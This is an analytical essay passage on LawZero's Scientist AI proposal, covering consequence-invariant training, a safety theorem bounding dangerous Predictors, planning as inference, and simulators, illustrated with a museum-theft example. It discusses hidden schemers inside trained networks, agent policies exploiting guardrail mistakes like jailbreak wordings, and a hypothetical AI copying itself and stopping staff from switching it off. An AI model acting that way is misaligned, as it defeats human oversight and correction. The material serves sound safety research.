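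Another remedy is to stipulate a model and ask what follows in it. Instead of writing "suppose a perfectly rational thief exists", one would describe the two-gallery game and ask where a maximiser goes. The answer doesn't depend on how likely such a thief is, and once someone has proved or computed it, it can enter the data as a factual observation. The method works even for the impossible pair, since one can prove that no such guard and thief could exist.

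The drawback of a stipulated model is that it contains only what somebody put in it. The proof that a thief goes to gallery A doesn't show whether the real gallery has a window or whether real thieves maximise anything. Anyone using the result has to ask the Predictor separately how closely the museum and its likely thieves match the model. This still seems the best of the three methods for idealised agents, because the separate question is about the real world and evidence can help answer it.

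### One model of choice for real and supposed thieves

The system also has to learn how agents choose. It could learn separate theories of burglars in police reports, attackers in security manuals and buyers in economics textbooks, or a single theory of how someone with certain goals and beliefs picks an option. Bengio and colleagues prefer a prior under which a theory's probability falls exponentially with its length. In the simplest version, each extra bit halves the probability. Such a prior seems to favour the single theory.

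Suppose each separate theory takes 600 bits, so three take 1,800. The general theory takes 1,000 bits, plus 50 bits for each kind of agent to describe its typical goals and skills, for a total of 1,150. The general theory is 650 bits shorter, so its prior probability is 2^650 times higher.

The theories also have to fit the data. If the general theory fits each record worse by an average of a hundredth of a bit, 65,000 records would be enough to cancel the advantage it gets from being shorter, and a system like this would train on far more. So a preference for short theories can't settle the matter unless the general theory fits about as well as the separate ones.

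In some cases, the difference between a real thief and an idealised one might take only a few bits to record. Quantal response can roughly describe both the paid players who chose among eight gates and the perfectly rational thief if one changes only its sensitivity. Writers also presumably draw on what they know of real people when they imagine thieves, so real and imagined thieves should have a lot in common.

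A general theory of choice fits other supposed agents badly. It predicts which move an agent would choose, so it doesn't help with the cryptographers' saboteur, who stands for every possible move. Authors can also be wrong about people. If the head of security believes that thieves never work in the rain, the thieves she imagines won't either, and a system needs to record her belief to explain her memos. The system will probably end up with a general theory of choice and many notes on how particular authors and fields depart from it.

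If so, what the system learns about real agents would also inform its answers about supposed ones, and vice versa. Police reports would improve its answers about imaginary thieves, and textbooks on strategy would improve its forecasts of real thieves.

### Does the truth of a claim explain why people make it?

Everything so far assumes that the Predictor learns to use latent variables about the world and does not simply learn what people tend to write. Bengio and colleagues call their version of this assumption "factual latent dominance". They expect that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will give a central explanatory role to facts other than communication acts. One reason is that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which cause what they write. Another is that a single fact can explain many texts by different authors. A third is that facts have to be consistent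 with one another, while people's claims can conflict, as when one person says the museum was robbed and another denies it.

This is convincing for the three robberies but less so for the rational thief, who isn't a fact and caused nothing. Still, the claim about him is based on some facts. Perhaps the side door is unwatched for ten minutes at each shift change, and thieves in general prefer unwatched doors. Those facts could explain why several consultants who visited the museum separately wrote much the same thing.

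But an author's beliefs are also facts about the world. "She believes that a rational thief would enter at the shift change" explains the memo very well whether or not the belief is true. So factual latents could dominate, as the assumption requires, even if the truth of the claim explained almost nothing. How much it explains depends on how closely people's beliefs on that subject follow the truth. When mathematicians agree on a theorem about a game, the best explanation is usually that somebody proved it. Forecasts about thieves are less reliable, because few forecasters find out whether they were right. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, so the truth about what is rational can explain very little of who wrote what.

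The rule about asserted claims would still make the Predictor give each of these claims a probability. When little connects a claim to observations, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express uncertainty or the system to abstain. The worse possibility is that the latent variable's meaning slowly changes. "A rational thief would enter at the shift change" might come to mean something like "security consultants would agree that a rational thief would enter at the shift change". Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would not fit all the paraphrases, contradictions and measurements connected with the claim. But claims about supposed agents have few such measurements, so the pressure toward the right meaning is weaker where the meaning is least clear. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift. He had arguments against it but could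 not completely rule it out.

A small experiment offers some support for the general idea. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on artificial examples, each with two statements that link a subject to an attribute. Every subject has exactly one true attribute. In a small share of examples, wrong attributes replace the true ones, and the truth of the two statements is correlated, much as some speakers are consistently less reliable. A model that can tell from the first statement whether the example is truthful will predict the second one better, so training favors keeping track of truth even though no label marks it. A simple weighted sum of the trained model's internal values could distinguish true statements from false ones.

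This shows that predicting text can be enough to make a model represent truth, at least when every question has one answer and speakers are consistent. However, the training text was not contextualized, and its statements were more like "three museums were robbed" than claims about a rational thief.

Direct evidence would have to come from training on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues list the empirical validation of contextualization as future work, and in March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the project as under way, with tests planned for each component. A later section covers experiments on other ways of framing training text. The Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning such a model on contextualized data could still provide useful evidence. They also suggest asking about the same claim both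 as a fact and as something a person might say, and checking whether the answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation.

For supposed agents, the most informative cases would be those where the popular answer is wrong and the right one is provable. In the two-gallery game, for example, if the guard is in A on 80% of nights, the thief does equally well in either gallery. Many people would probably write that a rational thief would still prefer A, or that the guard is there often enough to drive him to B. If a trained Predictor gave a high probability to "many people would say that A is better" and a low one to "A is better", its factual answers would be about the game. If it gave both a high probability, it would probably have learned only what people say about thieves.

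## The view that predicting an agent is different from being one

Suppose the museum's records suggest that one of its guards is planning a theft, and the head of security asks the Predictor about the guard's next shift. The Predictor gives 0.7 to "the guard will report that the side-door camera is broken" but only 0.05 to "the side-door camera will be broken". It is predicting that the guard will probably lie, without itself claiming that the camera will be broken.

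Predicting an agent and being one are harder to separate in an ordinary language model. Its developers train it to continue text, so it predicts the guard's report by writing it, including the lie. Bengio and colleagues think a model trained this way can also pick up the drives of the people it imitates, such as self-preservation. By contrast, the Predictor only returns a number for a statement about the guard, and his goals are part of what explains the records.

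The Predictor would be able to imitate the guard. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could recover next-word predictions from it by asking, for each possible word, how likely the guard's report is to continue with that word. A program that did this repeatedly could write the whole false report. The program would turn the Predictor's answers into a lie, but each answer would still be an honest estimate of what the guard would write.

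Here, "honest" means only that the answer depends on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory the system can consider, and never on the effects of giving that answer. An honest answer can still be wrong. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio compared the Predictor to a climate model, which produces the same forecast whether or not people do something stupid in response.

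### Training that never rewards an outcome

A climate model simulates known physics, but the Predictor would be a neural network whose workings nobody wrote down. The case for its honesty therefore depends on how LawZero would train it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the danger of an oracle that pursues long-run accuracy comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. Earlier writers had assumed that oracles would need reinforcement learning, but the Predictor would train only on existing records.

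LawZero's general rule, which it calls *consequence invariance*, is that training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about, or would bring about, once someone publishes them. This rules out some ordinary engineering, such as giving five versions to five museums and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that would partly select for the ability to make forecasts come true. LawZero has to choose between versions by how well they do on the fixed data.

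The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. In training it would answer questions such as "if you published 0.6, how probable would the theft be?", but those answers would not affect which number it learned to publish. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, ensuring that the system answers such questions accurately is an open problem.

### A guard who follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a random walk. We can picture the walker as a guard in a long corridor. He starts in the middle, at position 0, with positive positions to his right and negative ones to his left. Before each step, he reads the published probability that he will step right, then steps right with that probability, always keeping it between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast within those limits is correct once he has read it, so requiring accuracy doesn't help us choose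 between such forecasts.

A Predictor that wanted the guard at position 5 could exploit this by publishing 3/4 whenever he was to the left of that position and 1/4 whenever he was to the right. The guard would reach position 5 in ten steps on average and then stay near it, and every forecast would have been accurate.

Now swap left and right. The past stays the same, and every future is as probable beforehand as its mirror image, as long as nobody had a reason to expect one set of published forecasts over the mirrored set. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to give the mirrored answer to the mirrored question. Let Q(right | z) be its forecast at position z, and let

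b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2

be how far it leans to the right there. Invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z). The Predictor that steers toward position 5 leans right by 1/4 at position 2 and also at position −2, where it would have to lean left by 1/4. So it breaks the rule, as would any Predictor that pushed the guard toward position 5 from both sides.

But the middle of the corridor, position 0, is its own mirror image, so a Predictor that always pushed the guard toward it would satisfy the rule. Bengio and colleagues point this out and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's language can express, which they do not analyse. In a variant, the corridor is a ring and a random draw after release decides where the guard starts. No position is special then, so an invariant Predictor can't steer him to any of them.

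Few real events have such an exact counterpart. The coins are in one room and the teaspoons in another, and what is known about thieves applies differently to each room. The example explains well what it would mean for a Predictor to be neutral, but it is weak evidence that a real one would be.

The posterior provably has the symmetry, because relabelling equally probable futures can't change probabilities computed from them. A half-trained network won't have it, since its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that the training treat mirror images alike, so that it never favours a Predictor that steers toward 5 over one that steers toward −5. But a training process that produced each kind half the time would also meet this requirement, so something else has to make steering of either kind rare.

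### How often training would produce a dangerous Predictor

The safety theorem addresses this. Its users first choose a harmful event H and set a limit on how much the system may add to the risk of H. The theorem applies best to harms that would take many coordinated errors to bring about. A Predictor is *dangerous* if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than that limit compared with a system that never answers. This increase is calculated using the posterior.

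Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which is the training's measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. The theorem is that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

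The proof is short because the premises contain most of the argument. Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds | Proved, if training raises the dangerous share by no more than some finite factor |
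| R_shell is small | Argued, from the coordination that serious harm would take |
| C_bad is small | Argued, from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| The posterior is safe behind its guardrail | Assumed |

The argument about R_shell goes back at least to a 2025 talk in which Bengio said that agentic predictors are an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The paper gives the example of a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Suppose severe harm to 100 users would require the Predictor to pass 100 risky replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1 in 100 Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

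Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result is so small because the errors are treated as independent, and a network's errors often have a common cause. If a single misconception, such as the belief that slow manipulation is harmless, produced all 10,000 errors, and 1 in 100 Predictors had it, then 1 in 100 would be dangerous.

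An appendix generalizes the argument. It treats the Predictors in a band as points on a sphere with roughly one dimension for each possible question. If 10,000 of a trillion dimensions matter for the harm, they account on average for a hundred-millionth of a random point's squared distance from the centre, and much larger shares are exponentially rare. The appendix says this argument could fail if the errors that matter lie in directions where the loss barely changes, because dangerous Predictors could then be much more common. A shared misconception about a rarely tested subject might be such a case.

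R_shell faces a further difficulty because it also covers low-loss bands, where the comparison is with the extremely rare random networks that happen to predict well. Those networks would contain a great deal of information about thieves. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that not much evil could come from a randomly initialised network, which is true of typical random networks because they contain no information about the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need the stronger claim, which includes the low-loss bands. Researchers could refute it by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they could not confirm it by sampling alone, and random sampling would almost never produce a network in the bands that matter most.

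The argument about C_bad seems stronger. The best-understood way to get a system that pursues outcomes is to reward it for outcomes, and this training would not do that. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, because they shared some feature that it responds to. To look for such accidents, Bengio and colleagues suggest taking networks with about the same loss and checking whether anything visible to the training process predicts which ones are dangerous.

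### Schemers inside the posterior

Some theories in the posterior contain malicious agents. For example, the best explanation of the camera faults may be that the guard is planning a theft. One might worry that a system that gives these theories a lot of weight has something malicious inside it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. Updating on data doesn't give it a goal for its own answers, and it treats their publication as another event whose effects it must forecast. If theories with a hidden schemer came to dominate the posterior, people could find out by asking the system to explain the data. Those theories would also make the system more cautious. The more probable it is that the guard is a thief, the higher the estimated risk of theft, and the more answers the guardrail withholds.

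This is convincing for the guard, who exists and may be planning something. It offers less protection with supposed agents. The thief in the head of security's memo can't rob anyone, so even a detailed model of him doesn't raise the estimated risk. The danger comes from whoever asks about him, and the guardrail has to forecast what that person will do with the answer.

A network's weights could also contain a hidden mechanism that usually gives sensible explanations but underestimates harm when it matters. This would be a flaw in the trained Predictor, not in the posterior. It is related to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem, because a network may have beliefs that it can't express in sentences. They fall back on the argument that a hidden schemer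 would have to distort many estimates of harm in a coordinated way, which the theorem is meant to show is improbable.

### When the accurate answer is the dangerous one

Suppose a user asks how a competent thief would get into the museum, and the Predictor gives the loading bay a probability of 0.6, exactly matching the posterior. Then the answer contains no error for training to correct and needs no hidden goal to explain it. More training would bring other such answers closer to the posterior and make them more useful to a burglar.

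The theorem is about Predictors that deviate from the posterior, so the safety of this answer has to rest on the assumption in the last row of the table, which Bengio and colleagues state separately. They assume that if the guardrail used the posterior itself, all the answers it released during deployment would together keep the added risk within the limit. They stress that checking each answer does not guarantee this. Suppose the limit is a total increase of 2 in the log-odds of a theft, and the guardrail withholds any answer that adds 1 or more. A user asks about the shift change, the cameras, the latch, the alarm and the way to the coins, and each answer adds 0.8. All five pass, but together they add 4, which raises the probability of a theft from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. A running budget for risk might prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

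The theorem would also be of little use without this assumption. If the posterior were dangerous even behind its guardrail, most Predictors very close to it would be dangerous too, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the bound would exclude almost nothing.

The paper excludes misuse, so a burglar who talks the system into giving a correct plan is not a counterexample to its claims. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio added that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control.

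### Moves or classifications

Bengio and colleagues (2025) contrasted a chess engine with an ordinary classifier, but one could be built from the other. Someone could train a classifier, purely by fitting it to observations, to sort chess moves into good and bad ones. A program that played whichever move the classifier rated best would be a chess engine, even though nothing inside the classifier had changed and its outputs were simply called "moves" instead of "classifications". We can likewise describe almost any language model as merely predicting the next word, so we can infer little about what a system will do from a description that makes it sound non-agentic.

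Fornasiere and colleagues accept part of this view. They say text that sets up a goal is often enough to make a language model behave like an agent, because the model then imitates people pursuing goals.

The best reply is that how a system is trained matters more than what it is called. A system might be trained to raise a company's share price by taking many actions a second for years and learning from the results. If it is competent, it will almost certainly be a powerful agent, because training has selected it for its effects on the world. Today's language models are also rewarded for outcomes, but their tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the world. A system whose training score depends only on its answers, and not on what they cause, is at the opposite end of the range from the share-price system. It could still become an agent by accident, or by learning to copy the outputs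 of one, but this is much less likely. And if it can become an agent only when someone builds a program around it, people can choose whether to make it one, which they couldn't do with the share-price system.

Sceptics can accept the range and still doubt how much it helps. A system that predicts agents over long periods will learn how agents get what they want and might apply that knowledge to itself. Training without rewards for outcomes might also require much more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might restore some of the agency that the method removed. Nobody has measured either effect on a Scientist AI.

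The chess example conflates two kinds of goal. The classifier's ratings do contain the goal of winning, because a "good move" is one that helps to win, and anyone who plays the best-rated moves will pursue that goal. But the classifier has no goal of its own that would lead it to overrate a move, such as getting people to play more chess or stopping them from switching it off. LawZero's argument is about this second kind of goal. The relabelling objection shows that an honest answer will serve whatever goal the question contains, but not that goals of the second kind would appear.

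### An agent made from honest answers

Bengio has become more open about designing agents. *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, his 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, still proposed non-agentic AI as the safer path, for example as a monitor for agents that people don't trust. In the April interview with Wiblin, he said he could have communicated the idea better, since he had stressed predictors without goals while people were demanding agents. He said his next step after the guardrail was to design an agentic Scientist AI.

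Bengio explained that one can ask an honest predictor what he called "agentic questions", such as how probable it is that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Asking this about one action after another gives a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. Such a question is a *consequence query*, a question about what would follow if someone took a given action, and it doesn't have to mention a thief or any other supposed agent. Wiblin remarked that critics of the plan had once objected that this made an oracle too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio now treats it as a feature. He called the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing", since it decides whether to release an answer and has the single goal of avoiding danger.

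On this account, the system as a whole may act, as long as its goals are written where people can read them and none come from the Predictor. Bengio's main worry is that a policy trained separately from the guardrail could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find wordings that get past a chatbot's safety rules. He would therefore use one network for both and train it so the policy avoids cases where the guardrail is unsure.

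He said in the interview that the same kind of mathematics would give the agent similar guarantees, but the July theorem covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also warn that letting the Predictor learn from the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure toward hidden goals that their design removes.

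## The view that a good answer is already a plan

Bengio now wants to build an agent out of honest answers. Critics of oracles have long argued that a good enough answer about what to do is a plan as soon as someone reads it, even if nobody builds an agent.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) analysed ways to control an oracle, since a superintelligent system might have flawed goals. A debate about "tool AI" that year focused more on what the answers would contain. A tool AI would work out a course of action and show it to a person, as a route planner does, instead of carrying it out.

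To plan a route, a program takes the user's destination, predicts how long each road will take, searches for a good combination of roads, and displays the result on a map. A self-driving car finds a route in the same way, and differs mainly in that it then steers along the route instead of displaying it. The critics concluded that a powerful tool and a powerful agent would be nearly the same program inside, so most of the work needed to make one safe would also be needed for the other.

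They also thought the display step was harder than it looks. Suppose a tool advises the museum's curator, and its designers score it by how well her beliefs about the museum match the facts afterwards. It could score well by explaining things clearly, but also by persuading her to close the east wing, because there would then be fewer rooms she could be wrong about. The Predictor avoids this problem because its training never scores an answer by its effect on the reader.

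The wiki article *Oracle AI* reports a more general argument. Few of the many things an oracle could believe are correct, so something has to select the correct ones, and that selection is an optimisation process whose goal is correct belief. This is true, but such a process doesn't have to influence what the beliefs are about. A program that fits a straight line to the museum's visitor numbers also selects one line from infinitely many, without changing how many people visit.

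A result called *planning as inference* shows that an accurate predictor can supply a plan even if, like the Predictor, it has no part that searches for the best action.

### From a forecast to a policy

Suppose thieves who want the museum's coins can force the front door, climb in through the skylight, or hide in a cupboard until closing time. Of these thieves, 90% force the door, which works 1% of the time; 9% use the skylight, which works 10% of the time; and 1% hide in the cupboard, which works 90% of the time.

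If someone asks how the next thief will try to get in, the Predictor should give the front door a probability of 0.90. This would be bad advice for a burglar, because the front door works only 1% of the time. If the context also says "he got the coins", then by Bayes' rule the probability of each method is proportional to the share of thieves who use it multiplied by its success rate. This gives 0.90 × 0.01 for the front door, 0.09 × 0.10 for the skylight and 0.01 × 0.90 for the cupboard. All three products are 0.009, so each method has a probability of one third.

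A thief who chose at random in these proportions would succeed about 33.7% of the time, or (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 3, compared with 2.7% for thieves in general. The Predictor's output only describes the thieves who succeeded, but used as a policy, it is much better than the one thieves actually follow.

If the context says the thief used the same method on two independent occasions and got the coins both times, each success rate is squared. The products become 0.00009, 0.0009 and 0.0081, and the cupboard's probability is 0.0081 / 0.00909, or about 89%. An ideal thief who knows the success rates and wants only the coins would choose the cupboard every time.

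| Whom the question is about | Front door | Skylight | Cupboard | Success rate of someone who copies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any thief | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.7% |
| A thief who succeeded once | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33.7% |
| A thief who succeeded twice with one method | 1% | 10% | 89% | 81% |
| An ideal thief | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

AI developers use the second row's method on purpose. They have a language model attempt many tasks, then train it to imitate the attempts that succeeded. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact imitation never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the new rate is the average of the squared success rates divided by the average success rate, which here is 0.00909 / 0.027. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the new rate is never smaller than the old one.

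The gain can be tiny, though. Russo gives the example of two levers that pay off 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Someone who pulls each equally often wins 50% of the time, and imitating only the wins raises this to 50.005%. Always pulling the better lever would give 50.5%.

Conditioning on success also leaves a method improbable if hardly anyone would think of it. It can multiply a method's probability by at most one over the overall success rate, which for the coins is 1 / 0.027, or about 37. If one thief in a million would think of a method that never fails, its probability rises to at most 37 in a million. It would become more probable than the cupboard only if the context described 88 successes in a row. So answers about a successful thief will mostly be the better ideas that thieves already have, even though a question about an ideal thief calls for the best method there is.

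A burglar who also has the ordinary forecast can do better than copy the answer. Of all thieves, 1% use the cupboard, but a third of the successful ones do, a 33-fold increase. The skylight's share rises by a factor of 3.7, and the front door's falls to 0.37 of what it was. These ratios are proportional to the success rates, so the highest ratio identifies the best method. The burglar can therefore get the answer to a consequence query from two honest forecasts about thieves, without anyone asking that query.

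### Why the predictor has to do the planning

Real burglaries have many steps. If there are 20 steps with 10 options each, there are 10^20 possible burglaries, and nobody could ask about all of them. But a program could ask how probable each of the 10 first steps is, given that the thief eventually gets the coins. It could then pick one, add it to the context and do the same for each later step, asking 200 questions in total.

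This works only because each answer takes account of everything that might happen later. A first step is common among successful thieves partly because good second and third steps can follow it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows how to compute such answers by working backwards from the final step. For each situation and next action, the calculation finds the probability that everything from there on goes well. The logarithm of this probability plays the same role as the "value" of an action in reinforcement learning. A Predictor might compute its numbers another way, but if they are accurate, it has done the difficult part of planning.

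Levine's version also covers goals that someone can achieve to varying degrees. It adds a true-or-false variable to each step, meaning "this step was optimal", and makes it true with probability e^r, where r is the reward for the step. The reward must be zero or negative for e^r to be a probability. If we condition on every step being optimal, courses of action with higher total rewards become more probable. When chance plays no part, the most probable course is the best plan.

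The method is well established, and *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) traces it to work by Attias in 2003 and Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. In the form that *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes, the planner enters the preferred outcomes as a prior and infers the actions that lead to them. The goal is therefore one input to a probability calculation, and a user of the Scientist AI could enter it as the context of a query.

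### Plans that worked by luck

Where chance matters, conditioning on success makes plans too optimistic. Suppose the museum is lending a painting and must choose a route for the van. The safe route always causes 2 units of wear. The risky route causes none half of the time and 10 units the other half, for an average of 5. In Levine's model, the safe route is optimal with probability e^−2, or about 0.135, and the risky one with probability (1 + e^−10) / 2, or about 0.5. If both routes are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on optimality gives the risky route a probability of 79%, although it causes two and a half times as much wear on average. If each unit of wear counted three times as much, that probability would rise to over 99%.

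The mistake comes from treating good luck as part of the plan. If the trip went perfectly, the van probably took the risky route, because the safe one never goes perfectly. Levine recommends an approximation that fixes the problem by averaging over what might happen. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* instead assigns probabilities to whole policies according to their average results, which gives the van's safe route a probability of about 95%.

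For the two-gallery game with the guard in A on 70% of nights, the same formula gives gallery A exactly the same 62% as the quantal forecast. Only the user decides whether to use the equation to describe how people tend to choose or to recommend what to choose.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example. A player can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or choose one of two gambles. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. If past players chose at random, a third of those who got exactly 1 got it from this gamble. Someone who imitates the players who got 1 will average −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, and more data won't improve that average.

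This is consistent with Russo's theorem, because the chance of getting exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%. The theorem doesn't cover anything else the player cares about. Similarly, a burglar who asks how successful thieves got the coins won't learn how often the same method led to prison.

Paster and his co-authors found a way around the problem. Their program groups past attempts by what the player did, without letting luck affect the grouping, and conditions on each group's average result. In the gambling example, it earned the full reward of 1, while ordinary conditioning earned about −0.02 at best. So luck limits how good a plan you can get from a simple question, but someone who knows about the problem can ask a better question.

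### When copying a successful thief fails

The table assumes that each method works equally well for anyone. Suppose instead that every thief who hid in the cupboard worked at the museum and knew where the motion sensors were, and every other thief was an outsider. An outsider who hid there would succeed only 5% of the time.

The Predictor's answers about past thieves would stay the same and still be correct. But an outsider who copied the thieves with one success would get the coins about 5.3% of the time, and one who always chose the cupboard would get them 5% of the time. The skylight would have worked 10% of the time. To find this out, he has to ask about an intervention, because conditioning on "he hid in the cupboard" also changes who the hider probably is.

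Plans written one step at a time can also go wrong because the program treats its own choices as evidence about the thief. Once it has chosen the cupboard, it adds "he hides in the cupboard" to the context, and this is strong evidence that he works at the museum. The most probable next step is then for him to walk around the motion sensors, which an outsider wouldn't know how to do. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions. They arise when a hidden factor, here the thief's job, affects both what he does and what he encounters. The remedy is to treat each chosen action as an intervention, so that it no longer counts as evidence about the person who takes it. If there is no such hidden factor, conditioning on the actions works fine.

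This is a real limitation of conditional forecasts, but I doubt it offers much protection.

A burglar can describe himself in the query ("he has never worked at the museum"), which removes part of the difference. LawZero could also extend the Predictor to handle interventions on people's actions, and the extended version would give better plans.

### Steps that help with almost any goal

Suppose 20% of thieves start by getting a staff pass. A thief with a pass gets the coins 40% of the time, and a thief without one gets them 2% of the time. Given that a thief got the coins, the probability that he started by getting a pass is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.016), or about 83%.

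Thieves with other goals want a pass too. If a pass raises the chance of stealing a painting from 3% to 30%, 71% of successful painting thieves had one. If it raises the chance of stealing the café's teaspoons from 50% to 90%, 31% of successful teaspoon thieves had one, which is still more than the 20% of all thieves who have one. An accurate account of a successful thief is therefore more likely to include a pass whatever he was after, especially if his target was hard to steal. The same is true of distracting the guard and keeping the plan secret.

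Researchers call such steps *instrumental*, because an agent takes them for the sake of something else. Bengio and colleagues repeat the standard argument that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves and seek power because doing so is useful for almost any objective. They give this as a reason not to build such agents. But if the argument is right, an honest Predictor should also predict this behavior when asked about such agents. Suppose someone asks what a highly capable AI would do if it wanted as many people as possible to visit the museum. An accurate answer might well include getting money, copying itself to other computers and stopping the staff from switching it off. The Predictor could give all of these a high probability without wanting visitors or minding being switched off.

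Instrumental steps can also appear in answers to questions that mention no agent. Critics of the Scientist AI give the example of asking how to cure cancer, since an accurate answer might involve building an AI agent to do it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a powerful research agent, and the chance of a cure within 20 years is 30% if they do and 5% if they don't. If a cure is found in that time, the probability that someone built the agent is 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86%. Someone who took this as advice would build the agent, which is the kind of system LawZero hopes to make unnecessary.

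Asking about a cure *without a catastrophe* doesn't help much. If the agent would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, whether or not it found a cure, the 86% falls only to 83%. The new condition excludes the cases where the agent caused a catastrophe but keeps those where people built it and were lucky. This is the same mistake as with the van. The consequence query "if someone built this agent, how probable would a catastrophe be?" gets the answer 20%. So for safety, it is much better to ask what an action would lead to than how a good outcome came about.

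### What survives of the replies

One reply is that a distribution over actions is not a choice. The Predictor gave each method of getting the coins a probability of one third and did not choose among them. This is correct, and it matters for whether the Predictor has goals. But a burglar can roll a die to choose a method and raise his chances from 2.7% to 33.7%, or compare two forecasts and find the cupboard. Choosing is so easy that leaving it to him hardly makes the answer less of a plan.

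The reply is somewhat stronger when nobody knows what the options are. The Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so someone or something must first propose "he hides in a cupboard". However, a program could recover the text of a plan word by word from the Predictor's answers, and the Explainer is meant to propose useful statements. Finding options therefore takes extra work, but the design already includes most of what is needed to do it.

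Another reply is that a plan harms no one until somebody carries it out. This is also true, and the delay can be valuable because a reader can refuse to follow the plan, ask what it would lead to or show it to a colleague. But the protection depends on how well she understands the plan. The head of security can easily judge "lock the side door at shift changes". If the answer were a 400-page design for a new alarm system, she might have to take most of it on trust, and any steps she followed without understanding them would take effect much as if the system that wrote the design had carried them out itself. The delay also gives no protection against a reader who wants the harm.

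People also want many of these plans. A doctor who asks for the best treatment wants a plan, and an oracle that refused to give one would be much less useful. Even the answer about the coins has a good use. Each method accounts for a third of the museum's losses, so blocking any one would prevent a third of the thefts, as long as thieves didn't switch to another.

But on this reply, answers still contain plans, and designers have a reason to make those plans better. Suppose 80 patients with a mild illness only rest, and 72 recover. Another 20 have a severe form and take a strong drug, and 10 recover, although only 2 would have recovered without it. Of the 82 patients who recovered, 88% only rested. A severely ill patient who copied them would have a 10% chance of recovery instead of 50%. Doctors would therefore want a Predictor that can distinguish conditioning from intervening, which would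 also be more useful to the outsider thinking about the cupboard.

An answer *contains a plan* for an outcome if following it makes the outcome more likely, whereas a system *pursues a goal* if it gives certain answers because of what they would bring about. The arithmetic of the coins shows that the answers of any sufficiently accurate predictor contain plans, however someone trained it. This is no evidence that the predictor pursues a goal, since the numbers follow from Bayes' rule and would be the same if nobody ever read them.

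Changing the question can help to tell the two apart. An ideal thief who wanted to fail would force the front door, which fails 99% of the time, and an honest Predictor would be as accurate about him as about the thief who wanted the coins. A system that itself wanted the coins gone would have a reason to distort some answers, perhaps by making the cupboard sound safe to the head of security. If LawZero's training prevents such distortions, the plans in the Predictor's answers will serve only the goals in the questions. But some questions describe an agent without stating what it wants, and the Predictor then has to infer the goal.

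## The view that the risk depends on which agent a question calls up

The question "What would a thief do next?" doesn't specify the thief's goal, his skill or what he is willing to do. The Predictor, like anyone answering, would have to fill these in. On the third view, most of the risk comes from how it does this, because someone who asks only for a brilliant thief may get one who is also unscrupulous.

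### One predictor, many characters

This view grew out of experience with language models. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, argued that people disagreed about whether GPT-3 was an agent because they confused the *simulator* with its *simulacra*. The simulator is the trained network, which determines how likely each continuation of a text is, much as a law of physics governs what happens next in the world. The simulacra are the people and things that appear in the text. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics governed every stroke of the pen. Similarly, a thief in a generated story can want the coins without the network wanting them, and the network can equally well continue a story in which the guard catches him.

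According to the essay's *prediction orthogonality thesis*, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limits of the model's own ability. A better predictor can therefore simulate more skilled thieves, and it can also simulate inept thieves more convincingly.

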